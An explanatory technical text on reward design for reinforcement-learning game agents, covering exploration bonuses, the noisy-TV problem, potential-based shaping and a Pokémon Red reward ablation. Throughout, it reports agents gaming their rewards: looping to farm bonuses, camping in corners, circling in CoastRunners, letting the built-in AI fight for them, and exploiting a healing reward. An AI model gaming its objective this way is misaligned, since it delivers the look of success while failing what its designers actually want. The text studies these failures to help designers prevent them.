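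If a reward function contains both a survival bonus and a time penalty, only the difference between them matters. Whether that difference should be positive or negative depends on the game. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) note in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that a reward of 1 for every step alive is enough for a high score in *Breakout*, where the player has to keep a ball in play to knock out bricks.

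Even when an agent's task is to survive, it may do so in a way the designer dislikes. In *Reward Shaping in Multi-Agent Tag*, a personal project, a developer trained PPO agents to chase and evade each other in a walled arena. When the evading agent got a reward of 6 for lasting 200 steps, −10 for getting caught and nothing else, it camped in a corner. The developer found that a penalty for being close to a wall and a small bonus for moving prevented this better than increasing the other rewards.

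### Paying for novelty

Exploration bonuses are for games in which ordinary play almost never finds a reward. At each step the agent gets rₜ = eₜ + iₜ, where eₜ is the reward from the game and iₜ is a bonus for reaching something new. As in the lagoon, the agent returns to whatever gives it reward. The bonus shrinks as the agent gets used to a place, which should prevent an endless loop.

The simplest version counts visits. If the agent has been in a state n times, it gets a bonus of 1/n or 1/√n. Over 10,000 visits to the same state, a constant bonus of 1 would add up to 10,000, while 1/√n adds up to about 199 and 1/n to less than 10. By then, another visit earns almost nothing, so the agent has a reason to go somewhere else.

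Counting doesn't work well when the state is a screen image, because images rarely repeat exactly and almost every screen counts as new. Designers can instead count something coarser, such as squares on the game's map, or train a neural network to estimate how familiar a screen is.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, took the neural-network approach. Random network distillation (RND) uses two networks. The target network has random weights that never change, and it turns each screen x into a list of numbers f(x) with no meaning in the game. The predictor network trains on the screens the agent has seen and learns to produce the same numbers, f̂(x). The bonus is the predictor's squared error:

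i(x) = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

Suppose the target gives (0.3, −0.5) for a certain screen. If the predictor gives (0.1, −0.1), the bonus is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. After training on many similar screens, the predictor might give (0.28, −0.48), and the bonus would fall to 0.0008. The predictor's errors are small on familiar screens and large on unfamiliar ones, so the agent earns more by going to places it has rarely seen.

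On *Montezuma's Revenge*, PPO averaged 8,152 points with the RND bonus and 2,497 without it. The second score is far above the 42 points in the original PPO paper because training lasted much longer and used different settings. The average human score was 4,753, and Burda and colleagues believed their method was the first to beat that average without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. Their best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level but rarely completed the level.

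The bonus did not help in every game. On *Venture* it raised PPO's score from 0 to 1,859, but on *Pitfall!* PPO found no positive reward with or without it. Even in *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent rarely tried to save the two keys it needed for the last doors to finish the first level. Opening nearer doors brought points immediately, and the bonus for saving keys was too small to make up for losing those points.

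RND also gave the agent a bonus it could keep collecting. After collecting all the game rewards it could reliably get, the agent often kept playing with dangerous objects, for example by jumping back and forth over a moving skull or moving in between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that the bonus stays high because such situations are hard to reach and so remain rare in the agent's experience.

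Novelty can still be a good guide. In their study of curiosity, Burda and colleagues trained PPO agents with no reward from the game, only a bonus for situations whose outcome a network predicted badly. One agent discovered 11 levels of *Super Mario Bros.* The agents also learned to stay alive without a survival bonus, because dying returned them to the start of the game, which they already knew well. In a maze of nine rooms with a single reward at the end, PPO alone never found the goal, while PPO with the curiosity bonus usually learned to reach it every time.

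*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* suggests that rewarding novelty can raise scores because game designers lead players from one new thing to the next. In some games, such as *Atlantis*, the link between novelty and score was so weak that a curious agent could do worse than random play. When two curious agents played *Pong* against each other, they were not rewarded for winning points, and they learned to keep the ball going for so long that the game program stopped responding properly.

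### Flowers, water and the noisy TV

Peter Whidden ran into this problem with an early version of his *Pokémon Red* agent. He recounts in *AI Finds A Way* that his program stored small copies of the screens the agent had seen and compared the current screen with them at each step. If none was similar enough, the agent got a reward and the program stored the new screen.

At first this worked well, and the agent soon left the starting room and went outside. Then it stayed in a part of the first town with animated water, flowers and people walking about. Their random combinations kept producing screens that counted as new, so the agent could collect reward more easily by staying there than by travelling to the next town.

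The program rewarded each screen only once, but the supply of screens was practically unlimited. If five characters can each stand in 20 places, they can produce 3.2 million different pictures without the player moving. Whidden fixed this by raising the threshold for how much a screen had to differ from the stored ones to earn a reward. The animations no longer qualified, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map.

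A higher threshold can also hide changes that matter, such as a door opening in a corner of the screen, so the designer has to find a value in between. Raising the threshold still leaves the agent with no reason to do anything except see new places. According to GamesRadar's *AI spends 7,000 hours beating Pokemon Red's first gym*, the agent at first ran away from every battle, so Whidden had to add another reward. Pleines and colleagues, including Whidden, later found that their agent could exploit a reward for healing, as the section on *Pokémon Red* explains.

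Researchers call the general problem the "noisy TV". Suppose an agent gets a bonus whenever it fails to predict what it will see next, and it comes across a television showing random static. Training can't make the static predictable, so the bonus never fades and the agent has no reason to leave. A coin toss causes the same problem. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the best prediction is 0.5, and the squared error is 0.25 on every toss, no matter how many tosses the agent has seen.

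Burda and colleagues didn't see this happen in their games, so they built a test for it. They put a television in the nine-room maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although with enough training the agents sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently. One of the two bonuses was meant to ignore anything the agent couldn't influence, but it didn't rule out the television because the agent could change the channel.

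The same problem soon appeared in a real game, without a television. In the RND experiments, Burda and colleagues also trained an agent on *Montezuma's Revenge* with a bonus for failing to predict the next screen. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so an agent near the edge of a room could not predict whether one more step would take it across. The agent went back and forth between two rooms and averaged 400 points, fewer than PPO without any bonus.

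An early solution is to reward a reduction in prediction error instead of the error itself, an idea that *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces to 1991. Static never becomes easier to predict, so the agent gets no reward for watching it. But this requires measuring how much the predictor improves with each new observation, which Burda and colleagues think takes too much computation at a large scale.

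RND avoids the coin-toss problem because it doesn't predict the future. Its target network always gives the same numbers for the same screen, however the agent got there, so a predictor can in principle learn them exactly. The predictor would soon learn the numbers for the two rooms in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

Static is harder because each image differs from all earlier ones. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) describes a maze test in which the agent could switch on a television at any time and see a new image of random noise. The noise earned the highest RND bonuses. A PPO agent without an exploration bonus was unaffected because it gained nothing by watching.

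### What it costs to stop a loop

Designers commonly stop an agent from looping to collect a bonus in one of four ways: give the bonus only once, cap the total, make later bonuses smaller, or end the episode. All four can be tested on the example where the goal is 10 steps away and γ = 0.99. Walking straight to the goal there earns a discounted return of 18.70.

Rewarding only the first visit to each position removes the loop completely, as the new-maximum reward did in the corridor. In *CoastRunners*, each target could give a reward only once per race. In *StarCraft II*, damage to an enemy could earn reward only up to the health and shield the enemy started with.

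The designer then has to decide what counts as the same achievement, and Whidden's first version failed at this step. The program also has to keep a record of what it has already rewarded, and the screen may not show this record, just as it didn't show Sonic's maximum position. Some actions, such as healing after a fight, are useful every time, but a one-time reward stops encouraging them after the first.

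A bonus the agent can collect only once can also distract it. In the tag project, some agents got 0.1 for each of 36 areas they visited, up to 3.6 per episode, compared with 10 for winning. The developer believes this bonus drew the two players away from each other, though the experiments didn't test its effect separately.

The strictest way to give a reward only once is to reward only the final result. The StarCraft benchmark has an option that gives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* calls learning from wins and losses alone prohibitively hard in most of the battles. Agents can also still find shortcuts. Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues about early experiments without the extra rewards, in which the units ran out of the area the agents controlled. The game's built-in program then took over and fought for them, and the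 reward went up.

A cap on the total bonus is easier to program, since it needs only a running sum. In the example, a cap of 10 works because walking to the goal uses all of it. With a cap of 20, the best plan is to walk up to the goal, step back and forth ten times and then go in, which is worth 25.14. The right cap therefore depends on how much bonus the agent collects by reaching the goal without looping, and this varies from level to level. If the cap is too low, the agent gets no more guidance after reaching it. Clipping the reward at each step, as the *Super Mario Bros.* package does, doesn't prevent looping, because each small bonus in the loop is below the limit.

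Shrinking the bonus each time the agent repeats a step shortens the loop but doesn't necessarily remove it. When the agent is next to the goal, stepping back and forth once delays a reward of 11 by two steps, which lowers its discounted value by 0.22. If each repetition gives half the bonus of the one before, starting at 0.5, the second gives 0.25, so the agent gains from the first two repetitions but not from a third.

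Exploration bonuses shrink over training rather than within an episode, so a state that earned a large bonus early in training may earn almost nothing later. PPO's value function then has to predict a quantity that keeps changing. In the RND experiments, Burda and colleagues trained one output of the network to predict rewards from the game and another to predict bonuses. The agent also has to make use of a bonus before it disappears, because one new place often leads to the next.

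Ending the episode after a fixed number of steps limits the reward from any loop, but the agent can keep looping until just before the limit. With a limit of 50 steps, the best plan in the example is to walk up to the goal, step back and forth in front of it for 40 steps and enter it on the last step. This plan is worth 30.41. Going straight to the goal would be the best plan only with a limit of 10 or 11 steps, and in a real game a limit that tight would also prevent necessary detours, such as the one in Labyrinth Zone.

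Some designers end the episode only when the agent has made no progress for a while. That leaves time for long routes, but if the reward function also contains a time penalty, the agent can limit the total penalty by standing still until the episode ends. The inequality for dying early applies here too, with D = 0 unless the designer adds a penalty for ending the episode this way.

Ending the episode at death can also discourage exploration, because an agent that would lose all future bonuses may avoid a dangerous jump that could lead to a new room. Burda and colleagues therefore let novelty bonuses from later games count towards the return. They didn't do this for rewards from the game itself, because otherwise an agent could find a reward near the start, die on purpose and collect it again in the next game. Giving each reward only once per episode would not prevent this.

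## Shaping rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Long before PPO, a simulated bicycle rode in circles for much the same reason as the boat in *CoastRunners*. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance the bicycle and then ride it to a goal, which was 1,000 metres from the start according to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model using a Reinforcement Learning Approach* (2024). An untrained agent would hardly ever reach it by chance, so they also gave the agent a shaping reward for progress towards the goal.

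*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes an agent that learned to ride in circles and collect the shaping reward repeatedly. It earned reward while riding towards the goal and received no penalty while riding away. This failure led researchers to look for shaping rewards that can't change the best policy.

### A difference of potentials

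Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) gave the answer in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is usually higher the closer the state is to success. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the game's own reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential-based shaping. Ng and colleagues proved that it leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever potential the designer picks.

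The proof consists of adding up the shaping rewards. Over an episode that visits the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, their discounted sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so these cancel. The terms with Φ(s₂) cancel in the same way, and so do all the others except the first and the last:

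γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the final state has a potential of zero, or if the episode lasts so long that γᵀ is practically zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so this term changes every policy's return by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. Likewise, from any state s in the middle of an episode, the remaining shaping rewards are worth −Φ(s) whatever the agent does next, so they can't make one action better than another.

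A loop between two cells shows how the shaping rewards cancel. Suppose the cells have potentials of 0 and 1, and γ is 0.9. Stepping from the first cell to the second earns 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. Stepping back earns 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1, which is discounted to −0.9 because it comes one step later. The rewards sum to zero however many round trips the agent makes.

In the previous section, a bonus given only for moving closer made the same endless loop worth 5.26. Adding a penalty of 1 for each step back still left about 0.5, because the penalty comes one step after the bonus and is discounted more. The γ in the formula removes this remainder.

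The same method fixes the earlier example, in which the goal is 10 steps away and gives a reward of 10, and γ is 0.99. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, the shaping rewards add 10 to every policy's discounted return. Walking to the goal then returns 19.14, while stepping back and forth forever returns 10. The difference of 9.14 is the same as the return from reaching the goal without shaping.

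Ng and colleagues also proved that the formula is the only safe choice for a designer who knows nothing about a game's rules and rewards. For any shaping reward that isn't a difference of potentials, there is some game in which it can make a worse policy the best one. In a particular game, though, other shaping rewards may be harmless, such as a tiny one-time bonus for a coin on the only path to the flag. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies in a given task.

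### How game code breaks the guarantee

The proof requires a potential of zero in every state that truly ends the episode, whether the agent has won or died. Suppose a level has an exit halfway through that gives a reward of 10 and another at the far end that gives 8. The potential is 10 times the share of the level covered. Ignoring discounting, the agent should take the first exit. But if the program computes the final state's potential from the agent's position, shaping adds 5 to the total reward at the first exit and 10 at the second. The totals become 15 and 18, which makes the second exit the better choice.

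Many training libraries make a related mistake easy because they restart a finished game automatically and return the first state of the new episode as the next state. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, a program that uses this state for Φ(s′) subtracts the whole distance from the new starting state to the goal from the agent's reward when it reaches the goal, which penalizes it for ending the episode.

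Researchers disagree about what potential to use when a time limit ends an episode. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, require a potential of zero, because no later step will subtract the potential. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, use the state's ordinary potential and treat only the goal and deadly squares as true endings.

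Whether to keep the ordinary potential at a time limit or set it to zero depends on how the learning code handles the limit. Well-written PPO code adds the value function's prediction for the last state, as if the game went on. In the shaped task, an accurate prediction contains −Φ(s_T), which cancels the leftover potential, so the ordinary potential is correct. If the code treats the limit as the end of the game, the leftover remains unless the designer sets the potential to zero there. If a program reports deaths and time-outs with the same "done" signal, the learning code can't distinguish them.

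The shaping formula must also use the same γ as the learning algorithm. If PPO uses 0.99 but the game code uses 1, the shaping reward is Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which is 0.01Φ(s′) more than the correct value. The agent therefore earns an extra hundredth of the potential at every step, which gives it an incentive to stay where the potential is high. This mismatch can arise when someone tunes PPO's γ but forgets to update the copy in the game code. It can also arise when the agent acts once every four frames but the game code adds a shaping reward on every frame, because the formula then applies γ four times per action while PPO applies it once.

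Clipping can also break the guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. If an agent gains 20 in shaping reward over small steps and then loses all that progress in one fall, the fall should subtract about 20. If each reward is clipped to ±15, the fall subtracts only 15 and the agent keeps 5.

The agent doesn't need to know the potential. Khabibullaev and Dandekar point out that the terms cancel in every episode, so the guarantee also covers an agent that sees only part of the map, apart from a small remainder at the time limit.

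### Why learning changes anyway

Shaping helps even when it adds the same amount to every policy's return, because PPO adjusts the probabilities of single actions rather than comparing complete policies. It bases those adjustments on value estimates that start out badly wrong.

The ideal potential of a state is the return the best policy would collect from there. Suppose a goal gives a reward of 1 and γ is 0.9. The ideal potential is then 1 for a state one step from the goal, 0.9 at two steps and 0.81 at three. From two steps away, moving closer gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0, while moving away gives 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171. The agent can tell a good action from a bad one after one step, however far away the goal is. But the designer would have to solve the game to know this potential, as Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) note in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*.

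Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for algorithms that store an estimate for each action in each state, using shaping rewards produces the same updates as leaving them out and starting the estimates at the potential.

Something similar holds for PPO. Suppose the value function has learned the shaped task, so that it predicts V(s) − Φ(s) instead of V(s). The surprise at each step is then

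δ′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)] = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

which is the surprise without shaping. The advantages are therefore also the same, and shaping no longer has any effect. Its influence comes earlier, while the value function still predicts roughly zero everywhere and the shaping rewards go straight into the advantages.

During this phase, generalized advantage estimation (GAE) doesn't preserve the cancellation, because with λ = 0.95 and γ = 0.99 it multiplies later prediction errors by about 0.94 per step instead of 0.99. A two-step loop from a potential of 0 to 1 and back adds nothing to the discounted return but about 0.05 to the estimated advantage. Shaping rewards also change the standard deviation that reward normalisation divides by, so PPO may receive the game's own reward at a different scale.

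The point from which the designer measures the potential can matter even more. Suppose the potential in a platform game is Mario's horizontal position, and he moves 3 units right from position 3,000. With γ = 0.99, his shaping reward is 0.99 × 3,003 − 3,000 = −27. If the potential is instead minus the remaining distance to the flag, and he is 3,000 units away, the same movement earns +33, and moving 3 units left earns +27. Moving right earns about 6 more than moving left under both potentials, so the best policy is the same. But an untrained agent is penalized for every action under the first potential and rewarded for every action under the second.

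Müller and Kudenko studied constant shifts of the potential in Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the return of each action separately. Adding a constant c to the potential of every non-final state changes the reward by −(1−γ)c on ordinary steps and by −c on the last step. The discounted total reward changes by −c for every episode that ends, so the best policy stays the same.

Shifting the potential by a constant can cancel a time penalty on ordinary steps. If the game subtracts 1 per step and γ is 0.99, lowering the potential by 100 adds 1 to each ordinary step. If the agent's estimates start at zero, they then first change only where the potential rises or falls. A plain bonus of 1 per step would also do this, but it could teach the agent to stall. The shifted potential avoids this by also adding 100 to the last step.

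But the agent gets those 100 however the episode ends, including by dying. Müller and Kudenko warn that a large reward for every kind of ending can make an agent rush into a bad one, and a large penalty can keep it away from the goal. They consider the method less useful when episodes are short or when it matters how they end, which is true of many games. They report that experiments on small grids and two simple control tasks support their analysis.

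### PPO on a grid with lava

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested potential-based shaping with PPO. Their agent has to cross a 9 × 9 grid from one corner to the opposite one. A line of wall or lava with a single gap blocks the way, and the map changes after every episode. The agent has no memory and sees only a 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 area from its own viewpoint. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, minus a deduction that grows with the number of steps, up to 0.9 at the 324-step limit. Touching lava ends the episode without a reward.

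The PPO settings stayed the same throughout, with γ = 0.99, λ = 0.95 and reward normalisation. The main comparison involved four rewards:

- The sparse reward is the goal reward alone.
- The straight-line potential is minus the direct distance to the goal, scaled to −1 at the start.
- The shortest-path potential is minus the number of steps to the goal by the shortest route through the gap, with the same scaling.
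- The progress-only bonus pays for every increase in the straight-line potential and subtracts nothing for a decrease, like the bicycle's reward.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained 10 agents for 3 million steps with each combination they tested, 160 in all. They fixed the main comparisons and statistical tests before the runs. The table shows the results for the lava task, where "average success" is the success rate averaged over all of training.

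| Reward | View | Average success | Final success | Agents that never learned | Deaths in lava, first 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 7 × 7 | 0.56 | 76% | 1 of 10 | 22.5% of episodes |
| Straight-line | 7 × 7 | 0.45 | 61% | 3 of 10 | 53.3% |
| Shortest-path | 7 × 7 | 0.84 | 93% | 0 of 10 | 28.9% |
| Progress-only | 7 × 7 | 0.00 | 0% | 10 of 10 | 7.7% |
| Sparse | 5 × 5 | 0.44 | 71% | 2 of 10 | 18.7% |
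| Straight-line | 5 × 5 | 0.45 | 71% | 1 of 10 | 58.2% |
| Shortest-path | 5 × 5 | 0.79 | 89% | 0 of 10 | 43.0% |

Only the shortest-path potential helped. Its advantage over the sparse reward was barely significant with the larger view (p = 0.0499, where the usual threshold is 0.05) but clearer with the smaller one (p = 0.007). The straight-line potential made no detectable difference to average success with either view.

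The gap in the lava explains much of this. With the sparse reward, the agents soon learned to avoid the lava but often failed to find the gap, and 88% of the episodes that ran out of time ended on the near side. The shortest path goes through the gap, but the straight line often points into the lava. With the 7 × 7 view, 23.1% of final test episodes under the straight-line potential ran out of time before the agent crossed, compared with 6.1% under the shortest-path potential.

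None of the 20 agents with the progress-only bonus learned either the lava task or the wall task. They moved in loops in almost every test episode. Stepping back and forth between two squares takes six actions, including turns, and earns 0.118 each time. Repeating this forever is worth about 2.0, in the same range as going to the goal. The bonus used the same distances as the straight-line potential, so the agents failed because there was no penalty for moving away.

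Potential-based shaping also made early deaths more common. Both potentials are negative everywhere except at the end of an episode, where they must be zero. When an agent halfway to the goal steps into lava, the straight-line potential rises from −0.5 to 0 and the agent earns 0.5, whereas the best step towards the goal earns only about 0.12.

The shaping rewards total 1 over the whole episode whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, and only the goal adds the game's own reward, so dying brings no advantage. But a new agent's value function doesn't yet reflect this, so stepping into lava looks like a success. In a game, such deaths only slow training, but the guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged won't keep a real robot safe while it learns.

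Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried lowering the potential next to the lava, but this didn't help. The change can't penalise the fatal step itself, because the potential there must be zero. It can also penalise the agent for entering the gap, since the squares beside the gap are lava.

In the wall task, the sparse reward worked well, with an average success of 0.89 for the larger view and 0.94 for the smaller one, so shaping had little left to improve. With the smaller view, it lowered performance. The straight-line potential reduced average success to 0.82 (p = 0.002). With the shortest-path potential, seven of the ten agents learned well, but the other three got stuck in loops and never learned.

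The negative potential seemed to cause these loops. With γ = 0.99, an agent that stands still at a potential of −1 gets 0.99 × (−1) + 1 = 0.01 per step. In the failed runs, episodes that ran out of time had undiscounted rewards of 2.5 to 2.8, compared with about 2.1 for episodes that reached the goal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar therefore added 1 to the potential, which made the reward for standing still slightly negative, but two of ten agents still never learned.

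The cause is unknown. They suggest that an agent with a small view can't work out its position well enough for the value function to learn the potential, or that reward normalisation gives the shaping rewards an unsuitable scale, but they tested neither explanation. They also found no evidence that shaping helps more when the agent sees less. The experiments used only two small tasks and one PPO configuration, so the numbers may not hold for larger games. Still, they show that an agent can learn a task with one reward and never learn it with another, even when both rewards have practically the same best policy.

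### Extending the guarantee to exploration bonuses

An exploration bonus depends on what the agent has seen before, so it doesn't fit the formula for a fixed potential. One way to keep the best policy unchanged is to give the agent bonuses during the episode and subtract them all on the last step, scaled up to offset discounting. If the bonuses have a discounted value of 1 and the episode lasts 3,000 steps with γ = 0.99, the final penalty must be about 12 trillion.

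In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried this on *Montezuma's Revenge* with bonuses from random network distillation (RND), and the agent never scored a point. Subtracting each bonus one step after giving it worked better, but not as well as leaving the bonuses unchanged. When they faded the bonuses out by the middle of training, scores fell sharply as the bonuses approached zero and never recovered.

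Their own method, ADOPS, changes a bonus only when it would reverse the agent's preference. It needs two value functions, V_E for the game's rewards and V_I for the bonuses. Let Q_E be the game return expected after a particular action. The program calculates the bonus at which the action would look exactly as good as the policy's average:

B = V_E(s) − Q_E + V_I(s) − γV_I(s′)

If the action is worse than average for the game itself, the program keeps the bonus just below B. Otherwise, it raises any bonus below B to B.

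Suppose an agent considers jumping over a skull for a bonus of 2. The risk lowers its expected game return from 5 to 4, V_I is 3, and γV_I(s′) is 2.5. Then B = 5 − 4 + 3 − 2.5 = 1.5. With the full bonus, the jump would be worth 4 + 2 + 2.5 = 8.5, more than the average of 5 + 3 = 8. ADOPS cuts the bonus to slightly under 1.5, so the jump is worth slightly less than the average.

In potential-based shaping, future shaping rewards are worth the same whichever action the agent takes. ADOPS lets their value depend on the action, as long as they don't make an inferior action look best. Forbes and colleagues prove that some of these harmless rewards can't be written as a difference of potentials.

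All versions of ADOPS scored higher on average than ordinary RND, over 20 runs each. The difference was statistically significant only for a version that introduces the correction gradually (p = 0.038). Because value estimates are poor early in training, that version starts with uncorrected bonuses, so the full guarantee applies only at the end.

The ADOPS guarantee also rests on stronger assumptions. Its proof assumes accurate value functions and an algorithm that won't settle on a policy when changing one action would clearly improve it, while the proof for potential-based shaping is simple algebra and doesn't depend on the learning algorithm. Until the agent has found some of the game's rewards, the program can't detect when a bonus is pushing the agent toward a worse policy.

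### What the designer still has to know

The potential that worked in the lava task required a complete map and a program that computed the shortest route for every new layout. Straight-line distance required neither, but it didn't help. In the corridor with the locked door, a good potential would have to rise as the agent walks left towards the key and depend on whether the agent already has it. A designer can write such a function for a corridor, but a long game may have hundreds of keys, doors and detours.

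Adamczyk and colleagues avoid this work by using the agent's current value estimate, multiplied by a constant, as the potential. Across 40 Atari games and 10 million training steps, this raised the median score of an algorithm that learns action values, and a constant of about 2 worked best. Their proof that learning converges covers positive constants only up to 0.005 when γ = 0.99. The method helps little in the hardest games, because an agent that has never found a reward has no useful value estimates.

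Potential-based shaping preserves any faults in the original reward, even if the potential is perfect. In *CoastRunners*, the designer could add a potential for progress around the course, but circling in the lagoon would still be worth more than finishing the race, by the same margin as before. The guarantee is useful when the original reward matches what the designer wants but is too sparse. It doesn't help if that reward is a poor proxy, because the designer then needs to change which policy is best.

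Potential-based shaping doesn't overcome discounting either. Early in training, it can guide the agent towards a reward thousands of steps away, but that reward is still discounted just as heavily at the start of the game. Once the value function has learned the potential, the guidance disappears, and the discounted return PPO optimises from the start of the game is almost the same for winning as for standing still.

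## A complete reward taken apart: Pokémon Red

An agent's final score doesn't show what each part of its reward contributed. Pleines and colleagues published every term of their reward for *Pokémon Red* and trained further agents with one term missing or enlarged. In this 1996 Game Boy game, the player explores towns, forests and caves, catches creatures called Pokémon and uses them in turn-based battles. To win, the player must beat eight gym leaders and then the Champion.

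### The agent and its task

The experiments covered roughly the first fifth of the game. Pleines and colleagues measured progress by seven milestones: reaching Viridian Forest, beating the first gym leader (Brock), reaching the Mt. Moon cave, arriving in Cerulean City, beating the second gym leader (Misty), completing a quest for the character Bill, and defeating a thief. They skipped the opening errand, in which the player carries a parcel back to the first town, because it requires backtracking. In most experiments the agent began with Squirtle, a water Pokémon that has an advantage over Brock's rock Pokémon.

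At each step, the agent receives a small greyscale image of the screen, the two previous images, and a map of the nearby squares it has already visited. It also receives a list of completed story events and the health and level of each Pokémon in its party (up to six), but no direct information about their species or moves.

The agent chooses one of seven buttons every 24 frames, or about two and a half times per second of game time. Walking one square takes one action, while a short dialogue takes at least ten.

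An episode ends only when the agent runs out of steps. The agent starts with 10,240 steps and gains another 2,048 for each event it completes. PPO collects data from 32 copies of the game at once, and the variable limit soon makes them restart at different times. With a fixed limit, they would all restart together and fill the training batches with similar situations.

Each experiment consisted of five training runs with different random seeds, and each run took about 36 hours. Pleines and colleagues tested every run with 30 episodes at each of 25 points during training. The results below come from the point when each experiment's milestone score was best.

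### Four rewards and their exchange rates

| Reward | Amount |
|---|---|
| Events | 2 for each completed event, such as a trainer battle or a step in a quest |
| Navigation | 0.005 for each map square not yet visited in the episode |
| Healing | 2.5 × the fraction of its full health that a Pokémon regains, added up over the party |
| Levels | 0.5 × min(L, 22 + (L − 22)/4), where L is the sum of the party's levels |

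The level formula gives 0.5 per level until the levels add up to 22, and 0.125 per level after that. A sum of 22 is reasonable preparation for Misty, and the lower rate discourages the agent from endlessly fighting wild Pokémon to gain levels. Pleines and colleagues discuss the gain from each additional level, so the calculations here treat the formula as a running total and assume the agent earns its increases.

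A single event earns as much reward as visiting 400 new squares, gaining four levels below the threshold, or gaining 16 levels above it. Healing a Pokémon from zero to full health earns 2.5, more than any event, including beating a gym leader. The event reward is the same for a gym badge as for an optional potion from a bystander.

These rates don't take time into account. With γ = 0.997, an agent that could walk onto a new square at every step forever would have a discounted return of 0.005/(1 − 0.997) = 1.67 from navigation. Stopping for a battle that earns 2 at the end, and then going back to exploring, would increase the agent's return if the battle took no more than about 262 steps. Most battles should be shorter than that, so the two rewards are fairly well balanced.

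### Removing or enlarging one term

The table compares the agents with skilled human players, who completed 30 playthroughs. The figures after ± are standard deviations.

| Experiment | Milestones (of 7) | Beat Brock | Reached Cerulean City | Beat Misty | Squares visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 7.00 ± 0.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1,997 |
| All four rewards (baseline) | 4.19 ± 0.2 | 99% | 85% | 27% | 4,275 |
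| No level reward | 4.60 ± 0.7 | 95% | 79% | 31% | 4,560 |
| No healing reward | 3.94 ± 0.2 | 99% | 91% | 7% | 5,637 |
| Navigation reward × 10 | 1.04 ± 0.1 | 4% | 0% | 0% | 3,284 |
| No navigation reward | 0.00 ± 0.0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35 |

Without the navigation reward, the agent stayed near its starting point and never reached the forest. When the reward was made ten times larger, the agent explored almost exclusively and avoided battles and menus to save steps. The calculation above helps explain why. An endless supply of new squares would now be worth 16.7, so a battle that earns 2 is worth stopping for only if it lasts no more than about 37 steps. A short dialogue alone takes ten steps, so few trainer battles are likely to be that quick.

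The agent with the enlarged reward also visited fewer squares than the baseline, because completing events lengthens the episode. The baseline completed about 35 more events, which added over 70,000 steps to its episodes. Even with ten times the reward for new squares, the baseline's behaviour would have earned more over a whole episode than the other agent's. But the extra steps come at the end of an episode, thousands of steps after the battle that earned them, so at γ = 0.997 they have almost no effect on the agent's decision whether to fight.

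Removing the level reward seemed to help. The agent's strongest Pokémon still reached level 27, as in the baseline, because most events are trainer battles, which give experience anyway. But the average party shrank from 3.5 Pokémon to 1.6, so the level reward had mainly encouraged the agent to collect more Pokémon. Pleines and colleagues suggest that without this reward the agent could concentrate on events.

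The improvement from 4.19 to 4.60 could easily be chance. With five runs and a standard deviation of 0.7, the 4.60 average is uncertain by about 0.3. The milestone success rates in that experiment also add up to at most 4.31, whereas in the other experiments they add up to the published total.

Runs with the same reward often differed greatly. The baseline's average rate of beating Misty was 27%, with a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points. Pleines and colleagues left standard deviations out of their learning curves and say that including them would make the experiments difficult to tell apart. The two navigation results are too large for this variation to matter, but the ranking of the experiments between 3.9 and 4.6 is much less certain.

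### Too little healing, then too much

Healing had already caused trouble in Peter Whidden's earlier agent. Whidden had added a reward for the party's total level to stop the agent running away from battles. Most towns have a Pokémon Center, where a nurse heals the party and a computer stores Pokémon the player doesn't want to carry. According to GamesRadar, the agent used the computer to deposit a few Pokémon, and the party's total level dropped sharply. It then avoided Pokémon Centers and stopped healing its party until Whidden changed the reward again.

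Whidden's 2023 video about the project, *Training AI to Play Pokemon with Reinforcement Learning*, titles the chapter on this episode "PC Trauma". A simpler explanation is that generalized advantage estimation assigns part of the loss to earlier actions. If γλ is about 0.95, a common setting, an action ten steps before the deposit still gets about 60% of the loss. The agent therefore becomes less likely to enter the building, walk to the computer or make the deposit. The value function also learns to predict a low return inside the building. The agent would learn from more visits that only the computer is harmful, but it has stopped going there.

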